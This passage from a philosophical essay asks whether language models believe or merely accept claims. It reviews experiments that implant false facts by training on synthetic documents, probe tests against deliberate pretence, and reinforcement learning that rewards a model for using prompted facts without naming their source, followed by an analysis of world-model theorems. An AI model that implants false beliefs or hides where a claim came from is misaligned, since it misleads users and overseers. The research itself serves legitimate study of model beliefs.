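The next tests challenged the claim. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and to answer "according to what you actually believe". In another, the model had to find the mistakes in a passage that assumed the claim was true. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns of conversation.

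In these tests, the prompted model often stopped asserting the claim, while the trained model usually continued to assert it, except for some of the egregious facts. For example, the prompted model normally answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When told to answer according to its actual beliefs, it answered that voters had rejected the amendment. When told that another model with false beliefs had written the original answer, it corrected the answer and added that 59% had voted against. The trained model continued to answer that the amendment had passed, and failed to identify the mistake.

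The prompted model evidently still had the true result available while it asserted the false one. In this respect it resembles the lawyer, who can discuss the client's guilt as soon as the trial is over.

Slocum and colleagues used training to implant six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false claims, and the model switched between the true and false claims partway through in at most 10% of cases. Once, when reasoning about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

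Some trained models were less consistent. One was trained on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Training on documents can therefore also lead a model to rely on a claim in one context and reject it in another.

### Internal similarity to knowledge

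Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes to look for differences inside the models. They trained the probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then counted how often the probes classified the implanted fact as true and the original one as false. The probes did so for most facts other than the egregious ones, in both the trained and the prompted model.

So the probes classify a claim as true even in a model that would drop it when challenged. Adding a system-prompt instruction to scrutinise what the models had learned lowered the probe readings more for claims introduced by prompting than for claims introduced by training. One explanation is that these probes track which claims a model is currently using as premises, in which case they can't distinguish acceptance from belief.

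In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a linear probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on those about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about events shortly before then.

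The researchers found that a probe of this kind relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, such as what would happen if someone put a snail on the moon. This suggests that the model may store some implanted claims rather like suppositions. But the probe also relied on features for how normal or surprising something is, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model could represent a claim differently for reasons like this and still believe it.

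### What happens when a model pretends

Several control experiments compared implanted claims with deliberate pretence. In one, the prompt described the claim as false and told the untrained model to pretend it was true. The model then answered direct questions much as a trained one did, but gave up the claim far more often when told to scrutinise it. It also tended to give up the claim when a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those cases, the trained model much more often held on to subtle falsehoods and to false claims about events before the end of its training data.

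Other controls changed the training itself. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. The notice made training less effective at instilling the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model easily recognised such documents as false when asked. A careful human reader would have learned only that someone was spreading these claims.

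Instructions to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer asserted those facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, much as an actor can rehearse a part without coming to believe the lines. When placed at the top of documents instead, the same instruction weakened the implanted claims but didn't completely prevent them.

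### Facts that come with the prompt

Training a separate model for every false fact takes a lot of compute. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the tag containing the relevant fact before each document. Then they put new facts in the tag and tested the model in ordinary conversations.

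The main measure was how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes acted on a fact in the tag, but it nearly always said where the fact came from.

Mentioning the source can be a sign of acceptance, as when a lawyer says "according to my client". But it doesn't rule out belief, since people also cite newspapers for things they believe. After training, a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the source in at most 20% of cases.

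Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. They acknowledge that this could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without increasing its belief in the claim.

They therefore examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation is pushing the model towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training on documents, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the sign of disbelief had almost disappeared. The researchers got similar results after refitting the lens to the trained model, which makes it less likely that training had made the old lens unreliable.

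The trained model was also harder to talk out of the fact. Sutradhar and Roger told each model twice that it was wrong, the second time citing authoritative references. The original model still asserted the fact in 0.6% of conversations, the model trained on documents in 47%, and the model after reinforcement learning in 55%. Models trained on only one fact each kept asserting it even more often. The lens was less useful for predicting how firmly the model would hold particular facts. After reinforcement learning, the model was easier to talk out of facts that showed more signs of disbelief, but there was no such relationship before it.

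At the chosen learning rate, training didn't make the model more likely to assert a false claim when the tag was absent. The result is hard to classify. The model relies on the claim only when the tag is present, which is typical of acceptance, but it then often resists contradiction, and the lens shows almost no sign that the model registers the claim as false.

### Acceptance or weak belief

The main evidence that these tests separate belief from acceptance comes from the experiments with pretence. Researchers tell the model outright that the claim is false when they instruct it to pretend, so its behaviour is a known case of acceptance without belief. When challenged, prompted models behave like the pretending model, while models trained on documents mostly don't. Training under an instruction to pretend also had hardly any effect once the instruction was removed. If only the amount of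 training mattered, the model should have come to believe the claim at least partly.

One argument that entrenchment is a matter of degree is that the differences appear gradually. Most claims began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and further training helped the egregious ones most. A measure of a claim's plausibility to the original model accounted for about 60% of the variation in most of the results. A prompt may have less influence on a model than 40,000 documents do, in which case the prompted model believes the claim weakly and the trained model believes it strongly.

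Experiments with a simulated web search support this reading. When the search returned a detailed account of the truth, trained models became much less likely to assert the false claim. But a search that returned the false account affected the original model, which had known the truth, about as much. This suggests that the implanted claims and the model's genuine knowledge are about equally open to revision.

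How firmly someone holds a claim does not show whether they believe it or only accept it. A person may believe that a shop closes at six and give up the belief as soon as a friend says seven, while a lawyer who accepts a client's innocence for the purpose of the defense may argue for it through weeks of hostile evidence. To tell weak belief from acceptance, researchers have to test separately what happens when the purpose for accepting the claim ends and when evidence against the claim appears.

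| Attitude | The purpose ends, but the evidence is the same | The evidence turns against the claim, but the purpose is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Stops relying on the claim | May continue to rely on it |
| Weak belief | Continues to rely on it | Soon gives it up |
| Entrenched belief | Continues to rely on it | Often continues to rely on it |

The existing tests mix the two changes. The debates mainly supply arguments, so they measure entrenchment. Telling the model to answer according to its actual beliefs encourages it to drop any role it is playing, but the same instruction includes the claim that the model has learned something false, which would also shake a weakly held belief. The cases of possible harm come closer to isolating purpose because they raise the stakes without offering new evidence, though someone with a weak belief might still reasonably be cautious in those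 cases.

A prompt causes a further difficulty because it can change a model's purpose and its evidence at once. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained may have learned to go along with whatever is in the tag, or it may have learned that whatever is in the tag is true. In the second case, the tag is evidence, and the model believes the claim as long as it has that evidence. Removing the tag would have the same effect in either case. The researchers use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes a fact.

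The tests show that a prompted model can drop a claim and return to a conflicting one it had all along, which is a feature associated with acceptance. They don't show that the model's attitude to the dropped claim differs from weak belief. A better experiment would give one group of runs a claim as an assumption for an exercise, and another group the same claim as news from a fairly reliable source. The researchers would adjust the source's reliability until both groups gave up the claim equally often when challenged with arguments. They would then end the exercise without comment and set a new task to which the claim was relevant. If the first group stopped using the claim and the second didn't, strength of belief alone could not explain the difference.

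Even a clear result of that kind would leave open whether the second group believed the claim in the full sense. Slocum and colleagues define the depth of a belief by how closely an implanted fact behaves like what the model learned in its original training. A perfect score would therefore mean that the model treats the cake temperature the same way it treats the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If the model accepts the fact about Paris only as part of playing a helpful assistant, without believing it, then the same is true of the cake temperature.

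## The argument from functional necessity to belief

A general argument might seem to make detailed tests of belief and acceptance unnecessary. If a network could not do its job without a certain internal structure, and that structure represents the world as being a certain way, it is tempting to conclude that the network believes the world is that way. The argument has four premises:

1. The system could not perform as it does without structure S.
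2. S has the content p.
3. Relying on S is treating p as true.
4. Treating p as true is believing p.

So the system believes p.

People reason like this about each other. A cook who reaches for the salt without looking must have some internal state that records where it is, and we naturally say the cook believes the salt is to the left of the stove. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its four premises.

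### What a network needs and what a task needs

The usual evidence for premise 1 comes from ablation, in which researchers remove or overwrite a structure S and see whether the system still works. If the system fails, that shows that this particular network depends on S, but not that every system that does the same task needs S. A car needs wheels to carry passengers, for example, but a boat doesn't.

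Networks that predict orbits show how different the possible structures can be. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. A network could do this by fitting an ellipse to the path so far and continuing it, following Johannes Kepler, or by calculating the gravitational force on the planet and using it to find the next position, following Isaac Newton.

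The probe results varied with the number of earlier positions a network was given. In networks given 100 positions, linear probes accounted for about 99.8% of the variation in the shape of the ellipse and about 90% of the variation in the force. In networks given only two, the figures were about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force. So the task itself requires neither structure. Because Liu and colleagues used only probes, they didn't show that each network depended on what the probes found.

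To claim that one network believes something, we only need that network to depend on some structure S. A proof that every system good at some task needs S would be more powerful, because it would apply even to systems whose insides nobody has examined.

### Regulators and lookup tables

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, a claim known as the good regulator theorem. A regulator keeps another system in some desired condition, as Watt's governor does with an engine. Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean roughly something that behaves like a simplified version of the system it controls.

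Their proof establishes less than this. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A regulator that chose at random between two equally good responses could regulate perfectly and still fall outside the theorem.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the best regulator has a fixed response to each state of the system. That response could be the same for every state. If an engine always ran best with its valve fully open, a regulator that never moved the valve would be optimal, but its behaviour would carry no information about the engine. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports another criticism, that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are too loose.

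In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that intelligent systems need representations because of the number of situations they may face. The example is a greyscale photograph of Poldrack's cat wearing a hat. The photograph has 1,542,984 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are 256 raised to the power of 1,542,984 possible images of that size. This exponential growth with the number of pixels is called the curse of dimensionality. A system that learned the right response to each image separately could never see more than a tiny fraction of them. Yet a 2019 image classifier that had almost certainly never seen a cat in a hat gave the photograph a 99.5% probability of showing a cat.

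Poldrack concludes that intelligent behaviour requires representations that reflect the structure of the world, such as the fact that a cat is still a cat when its image shifts slightly. One objection is that the number of dimensions depends on how we describe the input. Poldrack replies that any useful set of senses will have enough dimensions to cause the problem. Even a fruit fly has about 5,600 photoreceptors. Poldrack allows that animals may learn some habits case by case.

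Poldrack gives a strong argument against lookup tables, but a system can reflect the structure of the world without representing it. Convolutional networks, for example, are built to treat all positions alike. The argument therefore shows that intelligent systems need some structure that suits the world, but not that they need a state with any particular content.

### World models in the policies of general agents

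Richens and colleagues proved a more precise result for an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. A transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and a world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on its goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

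According to their Theorem 1, anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can calculate a world model whose errors satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose n is 101 and P is 0.5. For an agent with no failures, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For an agent that does only half as well as possible (a failure rate of 0.5), it is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.10, so the estimate recovered from its policy must still be between 0.4 and 0.6. The theorem is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the maximum error for an agent with no failures is about 0.014, which is larger than P, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

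The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. Before pulling the lever, the agent must press a red button if it is aiming for "at most k" and a green one if it is aiming for "more than k". A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it presses green for every k up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, the lever must work about 70% of the time. Similar questions about other actions and states reveal the rest of the model.

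Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Their Theorem 2 is about agents whose goals only concern the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy doesn't reveal the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, it will choose a lever that works 90% of the time over a switch that works 20% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the lever worked only 30% of the time.

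Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that may act at random but see everything, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

Here n is the number of times the goal requires the agent to try the action, so the goals have 2n + 1 steps. If n is 100, P is 0.5 and δ is 0.25, the limit is about 0.09. The door example shows why the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide which button to press and then did its best would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but no one could learn anything about the lever from its choices.

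*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes results of this kind as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is more careful. It notes that we can view a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world, even though learning a policy need not involve explicit modelling.

### Recovering a model and finding one in use

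A patient reader could draw a fairly accurate road map from a book that lists the quickest route between every pair of towns in a country, even if the book contains no map. The world model in Theorem 1 is like that map. Researchers build it by questioning the agent about many goals and combining the answers, but the agent itself may never combine them.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use", and acknowledge that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Something inside the agent must make its choices fit the transition probabilities, but information about those probabilities could be scattered among separate mechanisms for different goals. The theorem also doesn't apply to BERT or Othello-GPT, since neither pursues sequences of goals.

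Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove something about an agent's internal state. Their agent faces a hidden condition that affects what its actions do, and it chooses each action using only its goal and its memory. Suppose two conditions require different actions at the same place. If the agent takes a wrong action there on a fraction η₁ of visits under one condition and η₂ under the other, the distance between the distributions of its memory states must be at least

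1 − η₁ − η₂

on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If both fractions are 10%, the distance is at least 0.8. An ideal probe that had to guess between two equally likely conditions would then be right at least 90% of the time.

They tested this in ForkWorld, a simple maze in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm to reach, but in some episodes the controls for up and down are swapped, and it has to discover this by trying an arm. Agents without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, while agents with memory did so 75% to 88% of the time. On the agents' first visit to the fork, probes could not detect whether the controls were swapped. When agents with memory came back after trying an arm, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time.

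This supports premise 1 better than a recoverable policy does, because the theorem concerns a state that the agent's choices have to depend on. However, Yamin and colleagues didn't edit the memory to confirm this dependence, and their trained agents fell well short of the near-perfect performance the theorem assumes.

### Accurate orbits and strange laws

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily researchers can overestimate what a successful network must have learned. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' later positions.

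They then examined the network with an inductive bias probe, in which researchers train the network a little further on small new tasks and see how it generalises. An ordinary probe reads the network's activations instead. The answers to the new tasks depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are what matters in Newton's theory. If the network had organised its knowledge in Newton's way, it should have given similar answers for systems in similar states and different answers for systems in different states, but it often did neither.

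In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that fitted the network's answers was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. Each of the other four samples produced a different formula, none of them Newton's. When they gave a learner the true masses and positions instead, its answers fitted the correct law every time.

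Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for nearby places. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't represent distances accurately can't calculate forces from them. Even after Liu and colleagues fixed this problem, networks that saw many earlier positions still fitted ellipses.

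These findings are compatible with Theorem 1. A network that accurately predicts the next position has a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because they require only the transition probabilities. It lacks the law that physicists would use to explain those probabilities. A network can predict orbits without containing anything about gravity, even though we explain orbits by gravity.

Vafa and colleagues got similar results with Othello. A transformer trained on the game was no better than an untrained one at treating different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board. This is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, which show that a network uses the states of squares to predict moves, whereas the inductive bias probe tests whether a network uses the board when it learns something new.

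### Does the structure have the content p?

Premise 2 can be applied to the memory of a successful ForkWorld agent, with p as the claim that the up and down controls are swapped. The best reason to attribute this content to the memory is that the agent needs the memory to do what its designers trained it to do. Poldrack makes a similar point about image classifiers. If someone imperceptibly alters a picture of a panda and the network labels it a gibbon, we know this is an error because we know which task the researchers trained the network to perform.

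A network's task is a better guide to what it should output than to what its intermediate states are about. As Vickers's weaker claims suggest, a network's success supports attributing only the content needed to explain that success. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct Othello boards, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal. A state that seems to be about the whole board may therefore be about much less.

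A necessary structure may also have no content. The ForkWorld agent has to move right along the corridor, so it can't succeed without whatever makes it press "right". Its success also depends on the "right" control working normally, which it always does. But nothing in the agent has to represent that the control works, and the structure that makes it press "right" may be more like one of Cummins's executed rules.

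A defender of the argument can limit premise 2 to states that vary with the facts, and can test weaker contents on further tasks. ForkWorld already shows that the memory can't just mean "press down", because when the controls are swapped an agent must press down to reach the upper arm and up to reach the lower one. The content "swapped" explains both choices, but so would others, such as "the control marked up moves me down". Even here, then, the premise needs some support from a theory of content.

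### Is relying on a structure treating its content as true?

Premise 3 is plausible because it is hard to see what treating a claim as true could involve besides letting it guide one's actions. For example, an agent that has discovered the controls are swapped presses "down" when it wants to go up, which is the right thing to do if they are swapped.

But a system can rely on a representation without treating it as true. A thermostat needs a setting to work, and a setting of 20 degrees represents the room as being at 20 degrees. If the thermostat treated that as true, it would never turn on the heating. Similarly, a chess program has to represent thousands of positions that aren't on the board to choose a move, and it would play badly if it treated each of them as the actual position.

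The obvious repair is to require that S change to match the facts and guide the system's actions accordingly. The ForkWorld agent's memory meets this condition because it changes when the agent learns how the controls work. The thermostat's setting doesn't, because it doesn't change to match the temperature of the room. The chess program represents both the actual position and possible ones, but only its representation of the actual position meets the condition. Premise 3 is reasonable with this condition added, but functional necessity doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, since the thermostat needs its setting just as much as its thermometer.

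### Is treating a claim as true believing it?

Dispositionalists have a good reason to accept premise 4. If a system acted as though p were true in every situation where p mattered, it would be odd to insist that it didn't believe p.

The objection is that someone who merely accepts a claim also treats it as true. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician can assume that there is one and derive a contradiction. The proof needs this assumption, but the mathematician believes the opposite. Functional necessity doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance, because a structure is necessary only relative to a task, and acceptance is also tied to a task. If a system merely accepted p for a task, we would still expect it to be unable to do that task without treating p as true.

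The natural reply is to consider more tasks, which Theorem 1 seems to support only in part. The theorem covers agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and an assumption adopted for only one goal would not help with the rest. But the agent could still use a separate mechanism for each goal, like the book of routes, so that no single state serves them all. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the agent's purpose changes while the evidence stays the same, which the experiments on belief depth would need to isolate. Premise 4 is therefore true only if "treating p as true" means doing so across different purposes, and no ablation on a single task can establish that.

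### The interpretationist reply

Interpretationists can say that belief requires only the right sort of success. A theorem by Virgo and colleagues seems to support this view. It states that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting in ways that will achieve its goal if those beliefs are true.

For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 24 degrees and on when it falls to 20. Once this cycle is under way, the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees while the heater is on, and at 21, 22, 23 or 24 while it is off. Virgo and colleagues' method takes the temperatures possible in each state of the thermostat as the content of its belief in that state. When the heater is on,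 the thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and when the heater is off, that it is between 21 and 24.

The same theorem applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue in ways that help solve the crime. They also stress that the observer chooses which goal and which of several possible sets of beliefs to attribute to the system.

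Most interpretationists want to avoid attributing beliefs to things like doorstops, so they require the attribution to explain something that a simpler description doesn't, and success at a task isn't enough to show that. More importantly, the argument no longer depends on S. If a system has beliefs because attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour, it doesn't matter whether the behaviour depends on one internal structure, on many, or on a different structure each time. Interpretationists can accept the conclusion, but not because of premises 1 and 2.

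### Necessity as evidence

A more modest reply is that functional necessity is some evidence of belief, but not proof. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely we would be to find functional necessity in a system that believes p than in one that doesn't.

Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a network believes p. We then discover that it can't do a certain task without a state that a probe decodes as p. Perhaps 90% of networks that believe p would have such a state, but so would 60% of networks that do the task without believing p. With these made-up figures, the discovery multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability only to about 27%.

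Now suppose we also find that the network continues to rely on the state when its purpose changes. If 80% of believers would do this but only 10% of the others, and the two findings are otherwise independent, this multiplies the odds by 8, to 3 to 1, and raises the probability to 75%. The second finding is much stronger evidence than the first because we wouldn't expect it from acceptance alone.

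The way researchers find these states further weakens the first kind of evidence. They usually look for something that a network depends on, and every trained network depends on many things. This is another reason to write down predictions before the experiment.

### The version that survives

The original argument fails because premises 2, 3 and 4 each need a condition that functional necessity doesn't supply. Adding those conditions gives a better argument:

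1. Changing S changes what the system does on a wide range of tasks, in the ways we would expect if S represented p.
2. No weaker content explains these results as well, and neither does the hypothesis that the system only presupposes p.
3. S changes to match the facts about p, and the system acts in ways that suit p's being true.
4. The system continues to rely on S when its purpose changes, but revises S when it gets good evidence against p.

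So S probably plays the role of a belief that p.

This version doesn't claim that S is necessary. S could still be a belief if a backup took over when researchers removed it, or if another system could do the same tasks differently. The conclusion is only probable, because researchers might find a better explanation of the results. Philosophers who think belief requires a certain history, or conscious experience, will want more than this.

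The theorems about necessity can help researchers decide where to look. If an agent does well in ForkWorld, its memory must carry information about the controls, so a probe that finds nothing there is probably faulty. The agent's memory also changes when it gets evidence, as the third premise requires. But Yamin and colleagues gave the agent only one kind of task, so nobody knows whether it would use the same memory for anything else. Researchers could train it both to reach the end of the maze and to report how the controls work, and then edit its memory from "swapped" to "normal". If only its movements changed, the memory would look like part of a skill for getting through the maze. If its report changed too, the case for calling it a belief would be considerably stronger.
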